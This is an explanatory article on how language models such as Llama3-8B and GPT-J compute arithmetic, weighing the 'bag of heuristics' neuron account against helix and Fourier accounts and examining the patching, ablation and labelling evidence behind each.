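# Heuristic neurons as an account of arithmetic in language models, and how it relates to Fourier and helix accounts

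## What happens inside a language model when it completes a sum?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Nobody programs the rules of arithmetic into such a network, yet Llama3-8B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, usually continues the text "226 - 68 =" with 158. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a network's weights and internal activity to work out how it computes such an output. Arithmetic is a good test case because every question has one right answer and there are several well-known ways to reach it.

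Researchers have proposed two explanations. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argued that language models rely on a "bag of heuristics", made up of many small units that each respond to one simple numerical pattern and make matching answers slightly more likely. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argued that the models place numbers on a helix and add them by rotating it, which is an algorithm in the ordinary sense. Both teams studied GPT-J (2021), Pythia-6.9B (2023) and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 (2024). These models are small and old by the standards of 2026, and neither result settles how a current frontier model does arithmetic.

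### From four tokens to one answer

Llama 3 receives "226 - 68 =" as four tokens: 226, the minus sign, 68 and the equals sign. A token is an entry in the model's fixed vocabulary, and in Llama 3 every integer from 0 to 999 has its own entry. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) confirms this for three models of the family. So the network receives 226 as one symbol rather than three digits, and it has to produce 158 in one step, without writing down a units digit first. Gemma-2-9B splits numbers into single digits, and Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that such a model must do extra work to put the digits together. Findings about single-token numbers may not apply to it.

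Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in GPT-J). Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, because each layer of the network leaves it in place and adds something to it. A layer has two parts. Attention heads move information between positions: at the "=" position, a head computes how much weight to give each earlier token and adds a transformed copy of what those positions hold. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward layer) works on one position at a time and moves nothing sideways. For the vector at any one position, then, a layer amounts to this:

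new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the "=" position by an output matrix with one column for every token in the vocabulary, which gives each token a score called a logit. Another function then turns the logits into probabilities without changing their ranking. The model's top answer is right if 158 has the highest logit. Since the answer is computed only from the vector at the final position, any information the model uses about 226 and 68 must reach that position before this multiplication.

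### What a single neuron adds

An MLP consists of thousands of neurons, 16,384 per layer in GPT-J. Each neuron *n* has an activation *a*ₙ, a single number that depends on the incoming vector, and a value vector **v**ₙ, which training has fixed. Leaving aside a constant term, the layer's output is

MLP output = Σₙ *a*ₙ **v**ₙ

In GPT-J and Pythia, the activation is computed from the incoming vector **x** and a second fixed vector, the key **k**ₙ. The network takes their dot product, called the neuron's preactivation, and applies a nonlinear function σ, so *a*ₙ = σ(**k**ₙ · **x**). Llama 3 uses a gated version, *a*ₙ = σ(**g**ₙ · **x**) × (**k**ₙ · **x**), where **g**ₙ is another fixed vector. The sum over neurons has the same form in all three models.

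Because the output is a sum, its direct effect on the answer also splits into one contribution per neuron. If **u** is the column of the output matrix for the token 158, then neuron *n* directly adds *a*ₙ (**v**ₙ · **u**) to the logit of 158, apart from the rescaling the model applies before its last step. For example, a neuron with an activation of 3 whose value vector has a dot product of 0.2 with **u** contributes 0.6. A neuron can also affect the answer indirectly by changing what later layers receive.

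The usual interpretation of this formula comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020). The key detects a pattern in the text, and the value favours tokens likely to come next. The researchers sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model, collected the 25 text snippets that activated each key most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. One key responded to phrases ending in a time range, and another to phrases ending in the word "substitutes".

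In the top layers, a value's top token matched the next word of its key's strongest snippet for up to 3.5% of neurons, which is thousands of times the chance rate but still a small minority. In the lower layers, the match rate was close to zero. Geva and colleagues also found that a typical input activates hundreds of neurons per layer, and that in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every neuron in it. This matters for arithmetic because the combined output of many neurons can rank an answer first even when no single neuron does.

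To see which tokens a value vector promotes, researchers use the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to a vector from the middle of the network as though it were the final one. Nikankin and colleagues applied it to neuron 9208 in layer 31 of Llama3-8B and found that the ten highest-scoring numbers were 250 to 259. The top ten for neuron 10226 in layer 16 were 922, 169, 322, 258 and six others, with no obvious connection. That neuron may still be useful. Its value vector may carry information that only later layers can turn into an answer, or layer 16 may encode information in a form that doesn't match the output matrix.

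### Finding the parts that matter

A neuron that appears to respond to numbers may still play no role in the answer, so both accounts rely on experiments that change activations while the model runs. In activation patching, the experimenter replaces one internal activation with the activation from another prompt. Nikankin and colleagues ran Llama3-8B on "21 + 17 =" and saved every component's output, then ran "226 - 68 =" with one component's output replaced by the saved one. If probability moves from 158 towards 38, the component affects the answer. Their score averages the relative rise in the probability of 38 and the relative fall in the probability of 158.

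Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that such a test detects only what differs between the two prompts. It misses a component that represents "a number comes next", because that component does the same thing in both. The direction of the patch also matters, because putting activations from a correct run into a corrupted one tests whether they are enough to restore the answer, while the reverse tests whether the model needs them. Kantamneni and Tegmark patch in the first direction. Nikankin and colleagues start from a prompt that the model solves and track both the answer it loses and the answer it gains, so the effect sizes in the two papers are not directly comparable.

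Ablation removes a component instead of swapping it. Zero ablation sets an activation to zero, such as that of one neuron during "226 - 68 =", and measures how far the logit of 158 falls. But zero is an arbitrary choice, and the component may never take that value. Mean ablation instead uses the component's average over many prompts. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, this deletes only the information that varies from prompt to prompt. A head that carries the second operand would still indicate that there is an operand, but no longer that it is 68. Either kind of ablation can understate a component's role when another component compensates for the loss, which Heimersheim and Nanda report for attention heads in other tasks.

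Faithfulness applies ablation to everything outside a chosen set of components, the circuit, and measures how much of the model's performance survives. Nikankin and colleagues first compute *NL*, the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token. Then

faithfulness = (*NL* of circuit − *NL* with everything ablated) / (*NL* of full model − *NL* with everything ablated)

Suppose that *NL* is 0.2 with everything ablated, 0.92 with only the circuit intact, and 1 for the full model. Faithfulness is then (0.92 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or 0.9. *NL* equals 1 whenever the correct answer has the highest logit, so a value below 1 on a prompt means that another token's logit was higher. A faithfulness of 0.96 therefore means that the correct answer's logit stays close to the highest logit on average, not that the circuit gets 96% of the sums right. The score also depends on choices such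 as which prompts are included in the averages.

### The circuit both accounts share

Using these tools, researchers in both camps have found that arithmetic happens in much the same places in the model. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) gave the first account of these locations in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*. They patched GPT-J on questions such as "What is the sum of 11 and 7?" and found strong effects in three places: the first MLP at the operand tokens, attention in layers 11 to 18 at the last token, and MLPs around layer 20 at the last token. They guessed that attention carries the operands to the last token, where the late MLPs compute the result.

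Patching activations between two questions with different operands but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18, tests whether a component carries the operands or the result. A component that carries the operands should still have an effect, while one that carries the result should lose its effect, because the result hasn't changed. In GPT-J, the last-token MLPs in the second half of the model fell from 40.2% to 4.4% of the total MLP effect, while the attention layers kept roughly the same profile. In Pythia 2.8B, the MLP share fell from 43.2% to 5.8%. This is good evidence about which components carry the result, but it doesn't show how the MLPs get from operands to result.

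Nikankin and colleagues filled in the map for Llama3-8B, and "226 - 68 =" can be followed through it. The first MLP enriches each number token on its own. One of its neurons fires for numbers above 100, so it responds to 226; another fires for numbers that end in 8, so it responds to 68. Then attention takes over. The second head in the list below acts early, the other two around the middle of the network, and all three write to the "=" position:

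| Head | Token it copies | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 16, head 21 | first operand | 226 |
| Layer 2, head 2 | operator | − |
| Layer 15, head 13 | second operand | 68 |

Each of the three positions seems to carry information only about its own token. The circuit worked as well as before when the earlier attention that could have mixed, say, 226 into the position of 68 was cut off. So the model first combines the operands at the last position.

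All four operations use these three heads, but each also needs others. With every MLP left intact, six heads in total are enough for addition (faithfulness 0.97), subtraction (0.98) and division (0.96). Multiplication takes twenty heads and still reaches only 0.90. The experiments used prompts that the model already answered correctly, so the circuit is a better description of how the model succeeds than of how it fails.

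To find out where 158 first appears, Nikankin and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the answer from the residual stream at one layer and one position. The probes succeeded only at the last position and only from about layer 16 on, the same layer where head 21 delivers the first operand. A successful probe shows that the answer can be read from the residual stream. It does not prove that the model uses the answer, but the timing fits the patching results well. Naganna and colleagues (2026) found the same onset in Llama-3-8B for sums written as symbols, as Python code and as word problems. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, found a similar pattern with a different method. They restricted models so that the last token received information from the other tokens in only a few middle layers and did all the remaining computation alone, and accuracy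 stayed high on many mental-arithmetic tasks.

The helix account also starts from this circuit. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 17 of GPT-J's 448 attention heads produce 80% of the effect of all the heads, and that the heads which bring in the operands are mostly in layers 9 to 14. They interpret the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 as then combining the operands, and those in layers 19 to 27 as writing the answer. This agrees fairly well with the 2023 experiment on the same model, in which the MLPs with the largest effect were in layers 19 and 20 when the result changed, and in layers 14 to 18 when only the operands changed.

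### Memory, algorithm or something between

Researchers still disagree about what the middle and late MLPs do at the "=" position once information about 226, the minus sign and 68 has arrived there. One possibility is that the model has memorised the answers. Its MLPs would then work as a lookup table, with an entry for "226 - 68" that doesn't help with "227 - 68". With operands up to 300 and no negative results, there are 45,451 subtraction problems, and the table would need an entry for each one the model gets right. Errors should then fall on problems that were rare in the training text.

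An algorithm would be a single procedure that treats all operands alike. For "226 - 68", the schoolbook algorithm borrows from the tens, takes 8 from 16, writes 8, and moves on to the tens. Llama 3 has no separate digits to borrow from, but other procedures don't need them. One is the rotation that Kantamneni and Tegmark propose, although they worked it out for adding numbers from 0 to 99, which doesn't cover "226 - 68". An algorithm should show up inside the network as intermediate quantities that many components compute and use in the same way for every problem.

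Between a memorised table and a step-by-step procedure, there is a third possibility: a large collection of partial rules. One neuron might respond whenever the result lies between 150 and 180, and another whenever it is even. Neither would identify 158 alone, but enough such neurons together could. This is more compact than a table because each rule covers many problems. Unlike the steps of a procedure, the rules don't depend on one another in a fixed order. Nikankin and colleagues place Llama3-8B in this category, "somewhere in the middle" between algorithm and memorisation. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, because a collection of rules that covered every case would give the same answers as a perfect algorithm.

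## How can many narrow neurons add up to a correct answer?

Nikankin and colleagues built their account from individual neurons in Llama3-8B. For each operation, they took the 200 neurons with the largest patching effect in each of layers 16 to 31, or 3,200 in total, and plotted how strongly each one fired for different pairs of operands. Many of the plots showed a pattern that could be described in words. For example, neuron 12439 in layer 24 fires for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, such as "226 - 68". A neuron like this, whose firing follows a simple numerical rule that applies to many problems, is called a heuristic neuron.

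Under the bag-of-heuristics hypothesis, the model reaches its answer by adding up small contributions from many such neurons. Each neuron raises the logits of the answers that fit its rule, and 158 gets the highest total.

A neuron's direct contribution to a logit is its activation multiplied by the dot product of its value vector with the answer's column of the output matrix. The activation depends on the problem and the dot product depends on the candidate answer, so the hypothesis needs the answers a neuron favours to match the problems it fires for. A neuron that fires for results between 150 and 180 but favours numbers in the 700s would raise the logits of wrong answers. The hypothesis applies Geva and colleagues' key-value picture to numbers, with numerical patterns as the keys and plausible answers as the values.

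The important neurons differ somewhat between operations. On average, only 54% of the neurons that are important for at least one of two operations are important for both. Nikankin and colleagues therefore analyse addition, subtraction, multiplication and division separately, and a neuron's rule for addition may differ from its rule for subtraction.

### From single numbers to results

The process starts in the first MLP, before any attention head has moved information between the operands and the operator. Llama3-8B also adds information about word order only inside its attention layers, so the first MLP responds to the token 68 in the same way wherever it appears, which makes its neurons easy to study. Nikankin and colleagues passed the numbers from 0 to 300 through the model and recorded the most important neurons. Two of these were mentioned earlier, neuron 7101, which fires for numbers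 above 100, and neuron 8969, which fires for numbers equal to 8 modulo 10 (those that end in 8). A third, neuron 6206, fires for numbers near 17 or 170. Since 17 and 170 begin with the same digits, this neuron may be responding to how the numbers are spelled rather than to their size.

Each of these neurons in effect marks a number as having some property, and attention carries that information to the "=" position. Some neurons there still respond to only one operand. Neuron 360 in layer 16, for example, fires when the second number in a subtraction ends in 8, as in "226 - 68". Its value vector gives the highest logits to 369, 271, 761 and 762, none of which is the answer, 158. Nikankin and colleagues call such a neuron an indirect heuristic, because it passes a feature to later layers instead of promoting the answer itself. A direct heuristic, such as neuron 12439, depends on both operands,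 and its value vector favours the expected results.

Neuron 1463 in layer 17 illustrates the difference. In additions, it responds to operands that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, and of the ten numbers its value vector promotes most strongly, nine end in 2. But when both operands leave a remainder of 2, their sum leaves a remainder of 4 and must end in 4 or 9, so those nine numbers would be wrong answers. They look more like a copy of the operand's remainder, which fits the idea that the neuron supplies information to later layers.

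If indirect heuristics do feed direct ones, they should tend to come earlier in the network. The paper gives labels for sixteen randomly chosen neurons, four per operation. Five have labels that concern only the operands, and all five are in layers 16 and 17. Of the eleven with a label about the result, ten are in layer 21 or later. The sample is small, but it fits the prediction. The contributions to the final logits can come in any order, but some neurons probably depend on others that fired before them, so the bag is not entirely unordered.

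The distinction between the two kinds is less sharp in multiplication. Neuron 9988 in layer 30 fires when either operand is a multiple of 13, and the ten numbers it promotes most, including 585, 936 and 546, are all multiples of 13. A product is a multiple of 13 whenever one of its operands is, so a rule about an operand can promote answers directly.

### Five types of rule

Nikankin and colleagues defined five types of heuristic after inspecting the activation plots by eye. The first three can apply to either operand or to the result.

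| Type | The neuron fires when | Settings tested | Example from Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | a value lies between *a* and *b* | widths of 10, 30, 50 and 100; for division 2, 10 and 100 | layer 24, neuron 12439: difference between 150 and 180 |
| Modulo | a value leaves remainder *m* when divided by *n* | *n* from 2 to 9, 11, 13 and 15; every possible *m* | layer 29, neuron 1647: difference divisible by 8 |
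| Digit pattern | a value's digits match a three-place template | a fixed digit or "any digit" in each place | layer 16, neuron 360: second number in a subtraction ends in 8 |
| Identical operands | both operands are equal | none | layer 30, neuron 8806: subtractions such as 45 - 45 |
| Multi-result | the result belongs to a small set | two to four values, division only | layer 24, neuron 9306: quotient of 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

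The tested ranges can overlap, and they are coarsely spaced. A neuron that fires when the second operand is between 105 and 205 gets the label "100 to 200" because its exact range isn't among those tested. So "150 to 180" is the closest tested range for neuron 12439 and may not give its exact limits.

The modulo settings leave out 10 and 100, since the remainder after division by 10 is the last digit, which the digit patterns already cover. They also leave out 12, 14 and everything from 16 up, because no neuron matched those. Still, the ten numbers that neuron 1647 favours most (192, 384, 288, 576, 336, 672, 96, 224, 608 and 768) are all multiples of 16. Its label, "divisible by 8", describes the problems on which it helps but is less informative about which answers it helps most.

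Digit patterns treat every number as three digits, with leading zeros where necessary. A dot stands for any digit, so 1.2 covers 102, 112, 122 and so on up to 192. The number 158 fits seven templates that fix at least one digit: 1.., .5., ..8, 15., 1.8, .58 and 158 itself. The last matches only one answer, and some of the model's rules are that narrow. For example, neuron 8806, which fires when the two operands in a subtraction are identical, also matches the result pattern 000. Its value vector promotes the token "0" most, followed by "000" and "00".

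Multi-result heuristics exist only for division, which has unusually few distinct answers. With whole-number division and operands up to 300, about half of problems give 0 because the second number is larger than the first. Even when Naganna and colleagues chose 200 correctly solved division prompts to vary the answers, they got only about 96 different quotients in symbolic notation. To find a neuron's set of results, Nikankin and colleagues look at the answers it promotes most and check whether two to four values account for enough of them. This makes the type more flexible than the others, because the researchers derive each rule from the neuron they then match it to.

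One neuron can have several labels. For addition, neuron 9208 in layer 31, which is most strongly associated with the numbers 250 to 259, has the labels "result 240 to 270", "result 250 to 300" and "tens digit 5". Every number from 250 to 259 satisfies all three, so counting labels overstates how many different things the neurons do.

Some rules fit none of the types. One neuron that the paper uses to illustrate "226 - 68" fires when the second operand modulo 50 is between 5 and 25. It fires here because 68 modulo 50 is 18. Its rule combines the range and modulo types, since the range repeats every 50 numbers. This is one reason to ask whether a periodic number code underlies the heuristics.

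### Matching a neuron to a rule

To label thousands of neurons consistently, Nikankin and colleagues compare the problems that a neuron responds to with the problems that a rule covers. They do this for every pairing of an important neuron with a rule, one operation at a time:

1. Run the model on each pair of operands from 0 to 300 and record the neuron's activation at the "=" position. This gives a grid with the first operand along one axis and the second along the other. In subtraction, pairs with the same result lie on a diagonal, so neuron 12439 shows up as a diagonal band. A rule about one operand shows up as straight stripes.
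2. For a direct heuristic, use the logit lens to see what logit the value vector gives each number. Put these logits into a second grid, in which the cell for 226 and 68 holds the logit of 158. Multiply the two grids cell by cell. Each cell then holds the neuron's contribution to the correct answer on that problem. For an indirect heuristic, skip this step and keep the raw activations.
3. List all the problems that fit the rule, and call their number *k*.
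4. List the *k* problems with the highest values in the grid.
5. Count the problems that appear on both lists and divide by *k*. If the score reaches 0.6, the neuron gets the label.

The subtraction rule "result between 150 and 180", endpoints included, fits 4,216 of the 45,451 problems, so *k* is 4,216. A neuron gets the label if at least 2,530 of its own top 4,216 problems fit the rule, which is a score of 0.6. That threshold is demanding for this rule, which covers only 9% of all subtractions, because an unrelated neuron would be expected to score about 0.09, or 391 problems.

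The test is much less demanding for broad rules. Half of all subtractions have an even result, so an unrelated neuron would score about 0.5 on "even". A neuron that fired only for results ending in 8 would score about 0.56 if it ranked all the other problems randomly, and it could pass if it responded slightly more to other even results than to odd ones. The label "even" is therefore weaker evidence about what a neuron does than the label "multiple of 13", although both must pass the same test.

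There is no independent record of which neurons implement which rule. Nikankin and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.6 by manually estimating how many false and missed labels different thresholds would produce. Naganna and colleagues kept the five types and the threshold when they extended the method to Python code and word problems in three Llama 3 models, so their results share any biases from these choices.

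The larger bias is in the list of types, which contains only patterns that people noticed. Some neurons with a clear effect on the answer match none of them. Neuron 14024 in layer 22 matters for addition, but its strongest numbers are 844, 839, 568 and 216, and its activation plot has no pattern the researchers could name. They acknowledge this and suggest that such neurons may also belong to the bag of heuristics, following rules that people haven't recognised. That is possible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute. A neuron with no describable rule could just as well be part of a different mechanism.

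### Adding up the contributions for 226 - 68

Rules that are each far too broad can together pick out one answer. Suppose, for example, that four heuristics are active for "226 - 68": the result lies between 150 and 180, its units digit is 8, its tens digit is 5, and it is even. Suppose also that each heuristic adds one unit of logit to every number that fits it. These weights are invented for illustration, and real neurons contribute uneven amounts.

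| Candidate | 150 to 180 | Units digit 8 | Tens digit 5 | Even | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **158** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **4** |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 258 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Of the numbers from 0 to 999, the range rule allows 31, each digit rule allows 100, and the rule "even" allows 500, but only 158 satisfies all four.

The reasoning holds for any set of rules with positive weights, as long as the rules behave perfectly. The correct answer fits every active rule, so it gets the contribution from each one and no other number can score higher. If another number also fits every active rule, it ties with the correct answer. Otherwise, the correct answer alone has the highest score.

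Removing one rule at a time shows what each contributes. Without the tens-digit rule, 158, 168 and 178 tie. Without the range rule, ten numbers tie, from 58 to 958. Without the units-digit rule, the five even numbers from 150 to 158 tie. Without the "even" rule, 158 still leads, since any number that ends in 8 is even. That rule is redundant, but it widens the lead over 157 from one unit to two. Overlapping rules can protect an answer against errors elsewhere, and losing one rule need not change it.

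The highest-scoring answer can still have a low probability. In the example, fifteen other numbers score 3 and another 138 score 2. When the model converts logits into probabilities, each extra unit multiplies a token's probability by about 2.7 relative to the other tokens. With only these four contributions, and counting only the numbers from 0 to 999, 158 would be the most likely answer but have a probability of only about 2%. If five neurons implemented each rule, so that every rule added five units, the probability would rise to about 90%. Many neurons with similar rules can therefore make a narrowly leading answer nearly certain, which is one reason the model would need many of them if each contributes only a little.

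Real neurons differ from this picture in two ways. They don't boost all matching answers equally: neuron 9208 gives its highest logits to 254, 255 and 253, and lower ones to 258 and 259. They also don't always fire when their pattern matches. Nikankin and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires for most subtractions with an even first operand but not for "226 - 68". In the invented example, a stray contribution of slightly more than one unit to 168 would make the model answer 168. Only interventions on the model can test whether the real contributions are large and reliable enough to produce correct answers.

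### Between memorisation and an algorithm

Nikankin and colleagues describe the bag of heuristics as a combination of "many memorized rules". Because the model stores rules rather than the answers to particular problems, they don't call this memorisation of arithmetic. The rule for neuron 12439, for example, covers 4,216 subtractions that a lookup table would have to store one by one.

Nikankin and colleagues don't call this combination of heuristics a robust algorithm, which would solve every problem correctly. Different heuristics fire for "226 - 68" than for "90 - 13", and a given problem may not activate enough reliable ones. Llama3-8B does make mistakes. On their project page, they add that a separate, algorithmic mechanism is unlikely to exist alongside the heuristics, because removing a few relevant ones damages accuracy throughout the training of Pythia-6.9B.

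This second distinction is harder to defend than the first. A set of rules that covers every case is as accurate as an algorithm, and it can be small. One hundred range rules (0 to 9, 10 to 19 and so on up to 990 to 999) and ten rules for the units digit would identify every result from 0 to 999, because each number has a unique combination of the two. If these 110 rules were perfectly reliable and had equal weight, the model would never make a mistake, and most people would call the procedure of finding the right group of ten and then the last digit an algorithm. A mechanism that adds up simple rules can therefore be systematic, depending on whether the rules fit together into a scheme that covers every case or training has left a patchwork with gaps and duplicates.

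Labels such as overlapping ranges, multiples of 13 and the set {1, 2, 7, 8} make the heuristics look like a patchwork, but the labels alone don't show whether they are one. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests that some heuristic neurons are parts of a more orderly process that handles each digit position separately. A neuron labelled as responding to results equal to 4 modulo 5 might actually respond to the units digit, and one labelled for results from 200 to 290 might respond to the higher digits. The evidence comes from a small exploratory study of neurons that showed patterns of the expected kind. This account also can't explain every heuristic, since no single digit determines whether a number is a multiple of 13.

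In the summer of 2024, a few months before the arithmetic paper, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* used the phrase "bag of heuristics" for a different task. It presented interim results on Othello-GPT, a small transformer with 25 million parameters that takes a sequence of moves in the board game Othello and predicts which moves are legal next. To do this well, the model has to keep track of the pieces on the board, and the results suggest that it does so with many separate rules about small areas of the board.

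One such rule is roughly that if someone plays on A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, the pieces on B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the result. The researchers also found 610 neurons that detect, almost without error, the board patterns that make one particular move legal. Their best guess was that the network relies on "a bag of independent heuristics", but they could not rule out that it also uses a single compact algorithm.

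A single rule can achieve more in Othello than in arithmetic. One suitable line of pieces makes an Othello move legal, so a neuron that reliably detects such lines is enough to identify the move as legal. In arithmetic, being even or lying between 150 and 180 doesn't make a number the right answer, so the model needs the overlap of several rules. Nikankin and colleagues, who cite the Othello work as concurrent with theirs, accept that heuristics could be enough to predict legal moves robustly. But they think it unlikely that any heuristic would generalise to all of arithmetic, which makes the model's reliance on heuristics there more surprising.

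The hypothesis also doesn't explain how a neuron computes the pattern it responds to. To fire for differences between 150 and 180, neuron 12439 must respond in the same way to 226 − 68, 200 − 40 and 170 − 5. A neuron that does this has already carried out much of the subtraction. The tags from the first MLP and the indirect heuristics could supply the information it needs, but a list of rules doesn't show how the network combines facts like "above 100" and "ends in 8" into a range for the difference.

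## What is the evidence that these neurons do the work?

If Llama3-8B answers "226 - 68 =" by adding up heuristics, a limited set of neurons should be enough to produce 158. Removing the neurons whose rules fit this problem should make the model fail on it, while removing unrelated ones should do much less harm. Nikankin and colleagues tested these predictions, and two later studies of Llama 3 models extended the tests. Together, the results give strong evidence that the answer depends on a small set of neurons in the later layers. It is harder to show that those neurons follow the rules in their labels.

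### How few neurons are enough

Nikankin and colleagues kept only the neurons with the largest patching effects in layers 16 to 31 of Llama3-8B and replaced the other neurons' activations with averages. Faithfulness remained high with 200 neurons per layer, or roughly 1.5%. In the first MLP, 1% of the neurons were enough, even when the later layers also kept only their top 1%. Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J gave similar results.

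Faithfulness is only a proxy for accuracy, so this result shows that 200 neurons per layer keep the right answer near the top of the model's ranking, but not necessarily first. The score also overstates what the neurons contribute. Its zero point is a network in which every component is set to its average, including the attention heads that deliver the operands, so part of the score comes from leaving those heads intact. A fairer comparison keeps the same heads and early layers but picks the later neurons at random. Naganna and colleagues ran this control in their version of the experiment, and the random neurons consistently did worse than the selected ones.

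In *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) zeroed the 320 neurons in layers 16 to 31 of Llama3-8B with the largest patching effects on addition, an average of 20 per layer. Accuracy on sums up to 999 fell from 92.0% to 0.3%. When they zeroed 320 random neurons instead, accuracy was 92.1%. So a very small group of neurons is necessary for addition, although this experiment doesn't test whether those neurons are sufficient on their own.

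*Modular Arithmetic* found that on average 60.3% of the neurons in a layer of Llama 3 8B are sensitive to one digit position, such as the units. This is compatible with the claim of sparsity because the paper selected neurons by a different standard, the Fisher score. The score is high when a neuron's activation differs between problems with different digits at that position and varies little among problems with the same digits. A neuron can score high and have almost no influence on the answer. Patching counts only neurons that change the output, so 1.5% is the share that is enough to keep the correct logit high, and many more neurons may carry information about the numbers.

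The top 200 may also leave out neurons that the model normally relies on, if dormant backups hide their effect. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes work by McGrath and colleagues in which backups hide effects in this way.

### What it takes to get a label

The matching procedure gave at least one heuristic label to 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation. This is impressive only if the procedure would label a much smaller share of neurons that follow no such rule. Nikankin and colleagues estimated false matches by hand when they set the threshold at 0.6, but they didn't report how many labels the procedure would give to randomly chosen neurons.

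For addition with operands up to 300, the paper's ranges, remainders and digit patterns give more than 2,000 candidate rules, and a neuron needs to match only one. But with 90,601 such additions, a neuron whose activations ranked them at random would have practically no chance of reaching the 0.6 threshold, even on a rule that covers half of them.

Misleading labels more likely come from neurons whose activation varies in an orderly way but doesn't follow the rule. The matching score depends only on how a neuron ranks the problems, not on how much its activation differs between them. Suppose a neuron's activation falls steadily as the first operand rises from 0 to 300. The 30,401 additions that activate it most are exactly those in which the first operand is between 0 and 100, so it gets a perfect score for that range. A neuron that fired at full strength up to 100 and then switched off would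 get the same label. Neuron 10226 in layer 16 has the labels "first operand 0 to 50", "first operand 0 to 100" and "second operand 0 to 100", which would fit either a gradual fall in activation as the operands grow or a set of separate rules.

Very narrow rules have the opposite weakness. Only one of these additions, 300 + 300, gives 600. A neuron whose contribution grows with the size of the sum would contribute most on that problem, and so score a perfect 1 on the digit pattern 600. The published algorithm doesn't require a minimum number of matching problems, so it wouldn't exclude this label.

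The share of neurons that get a label varies widely between studies:

| Study of Llama3-8B | Operation | Neurons tested | Rules | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | each of the four | 3,200 | all five types | 91% |
| Naganna and colleagues | addition | 784 | all five types | 76% |
| Naganna and colleagues | subtraction | 803 | all five types | 95% |
| Naganna and colleagues | multiplication | 733 | all five types | 100% |
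| Naganna and colleagues | division | 768 | all five types | 55% |
| Du and colleagues | addition | 320 | one digit of the result | 21% |

The low figure in the last row doesn't refute the 91%, because Du and colleagues allowed only 30 rules, one for each possible digit in the units, tens and hundreds places of the result. They also describe a slightly different matching procedure that uses activations alone. Their figure does suggest that the share of labelled neurons depends heavily on how many rules are allowed. They concluded that the prompts that activate a neuron most strongly give an incomplete picture of what it does.

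A neuron's label can also depend on which data researchers use. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron of the language model BERT suggested that it responded to song titles. When the researchers switched to questions from Wikipedia, the top sentences had nothing to do with song titles. The arithmetic procedure is partly protected against this mistake because it ranks every pair of operands and usually compares hundreds or thousands of problems instead of a handful. But its labels still come from one prompt format and operands up to 300.

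Naganna and colleagues checked how much a neuron's heuristics depend on the format of the problem. They labelled the same neurons separately for problems in symbols, in Python code and in words, and grouped the labels into families such as "result range" or "operand modulo". They then measured how much each neuron's families overlapped between formats, dividing the number of families found in both formats by the number found in either. For addition, the average overlap was 0.70, compared with 0.32 when they shuffled the labels among the neurons. For multiplication, it was 0.76, compared with 0.57.

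The labels therefore reflect something stable about each neuron. For multiplication, however, the shuffled figure is high because any two neurons tend to share more than half of their families, so a neuron's families do little to distinguish it from the others. The families are also coarse, since "result is even" and "result leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7" count as the same one. Even at this level, only 30.6% of neurons on average had exactly the same families in all three formats. The test also can't show how often the labeling procedure labels a neuron by accident, because the shuffled neurons keep the labels the procedure gave them.

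### Removing one rule at a time

Nikankin and colleagues next tested whether the labelled neurons affect the model's accuracy on the problems their labels describe. For each heuristic, such as "the first operand is even", they sampled 100 prompts that fit it and 100 that didn't. They then set every neuron with that label to zero and measured accuracy again.

Accuracy on the matching prompts fell by an average of 29 points, from 95% to about 66%. For most heuristics, accuracy fell less on the other prompts. The 95% starting figure is odd, because the paper describes the model as having answered all these prompts correctly, which would put accuracy at 100%.

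The researchers offer two reasons why accuracy didn't fall further. Some neurons fail to fire on problems that fit their rule, and every problem has other heuristics that support its answer. The hypothesis predicts this redundancy, but with both allowances it would also fit an average drop of 10 points or of 60. The comparison between matching and non-matching prompts is more informative than the size of the drop.

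According to a set of online reading notes on the paper, part of this difference comes from how the test was designed. The experimenters labelled neurons by the prompts on which they were most active or contributed most, so removing them was likely to affect those prompts more than others. They also used all pairs of operands up to 300 to assign the labels, which left no separate problems for testing them. The experiment still shows that the labelled neurons are strong enough to change some answers, but this is a more modest result.

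### Removing the neurons behind one answer

In their other knockout experiment, Nikankin and colleagues targeted the neurons relevant to a single problem. For "226 - 68", for example, they collected every heuristic that fits 226, 68 or the true result, 158, and zeroed the neurons that match those heuristics best. As a control, they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen neurons from heuristics that don't fit the problem. Zeroing the fitting neurons hurt performance far more than the control in both Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. The difference was smaller in Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

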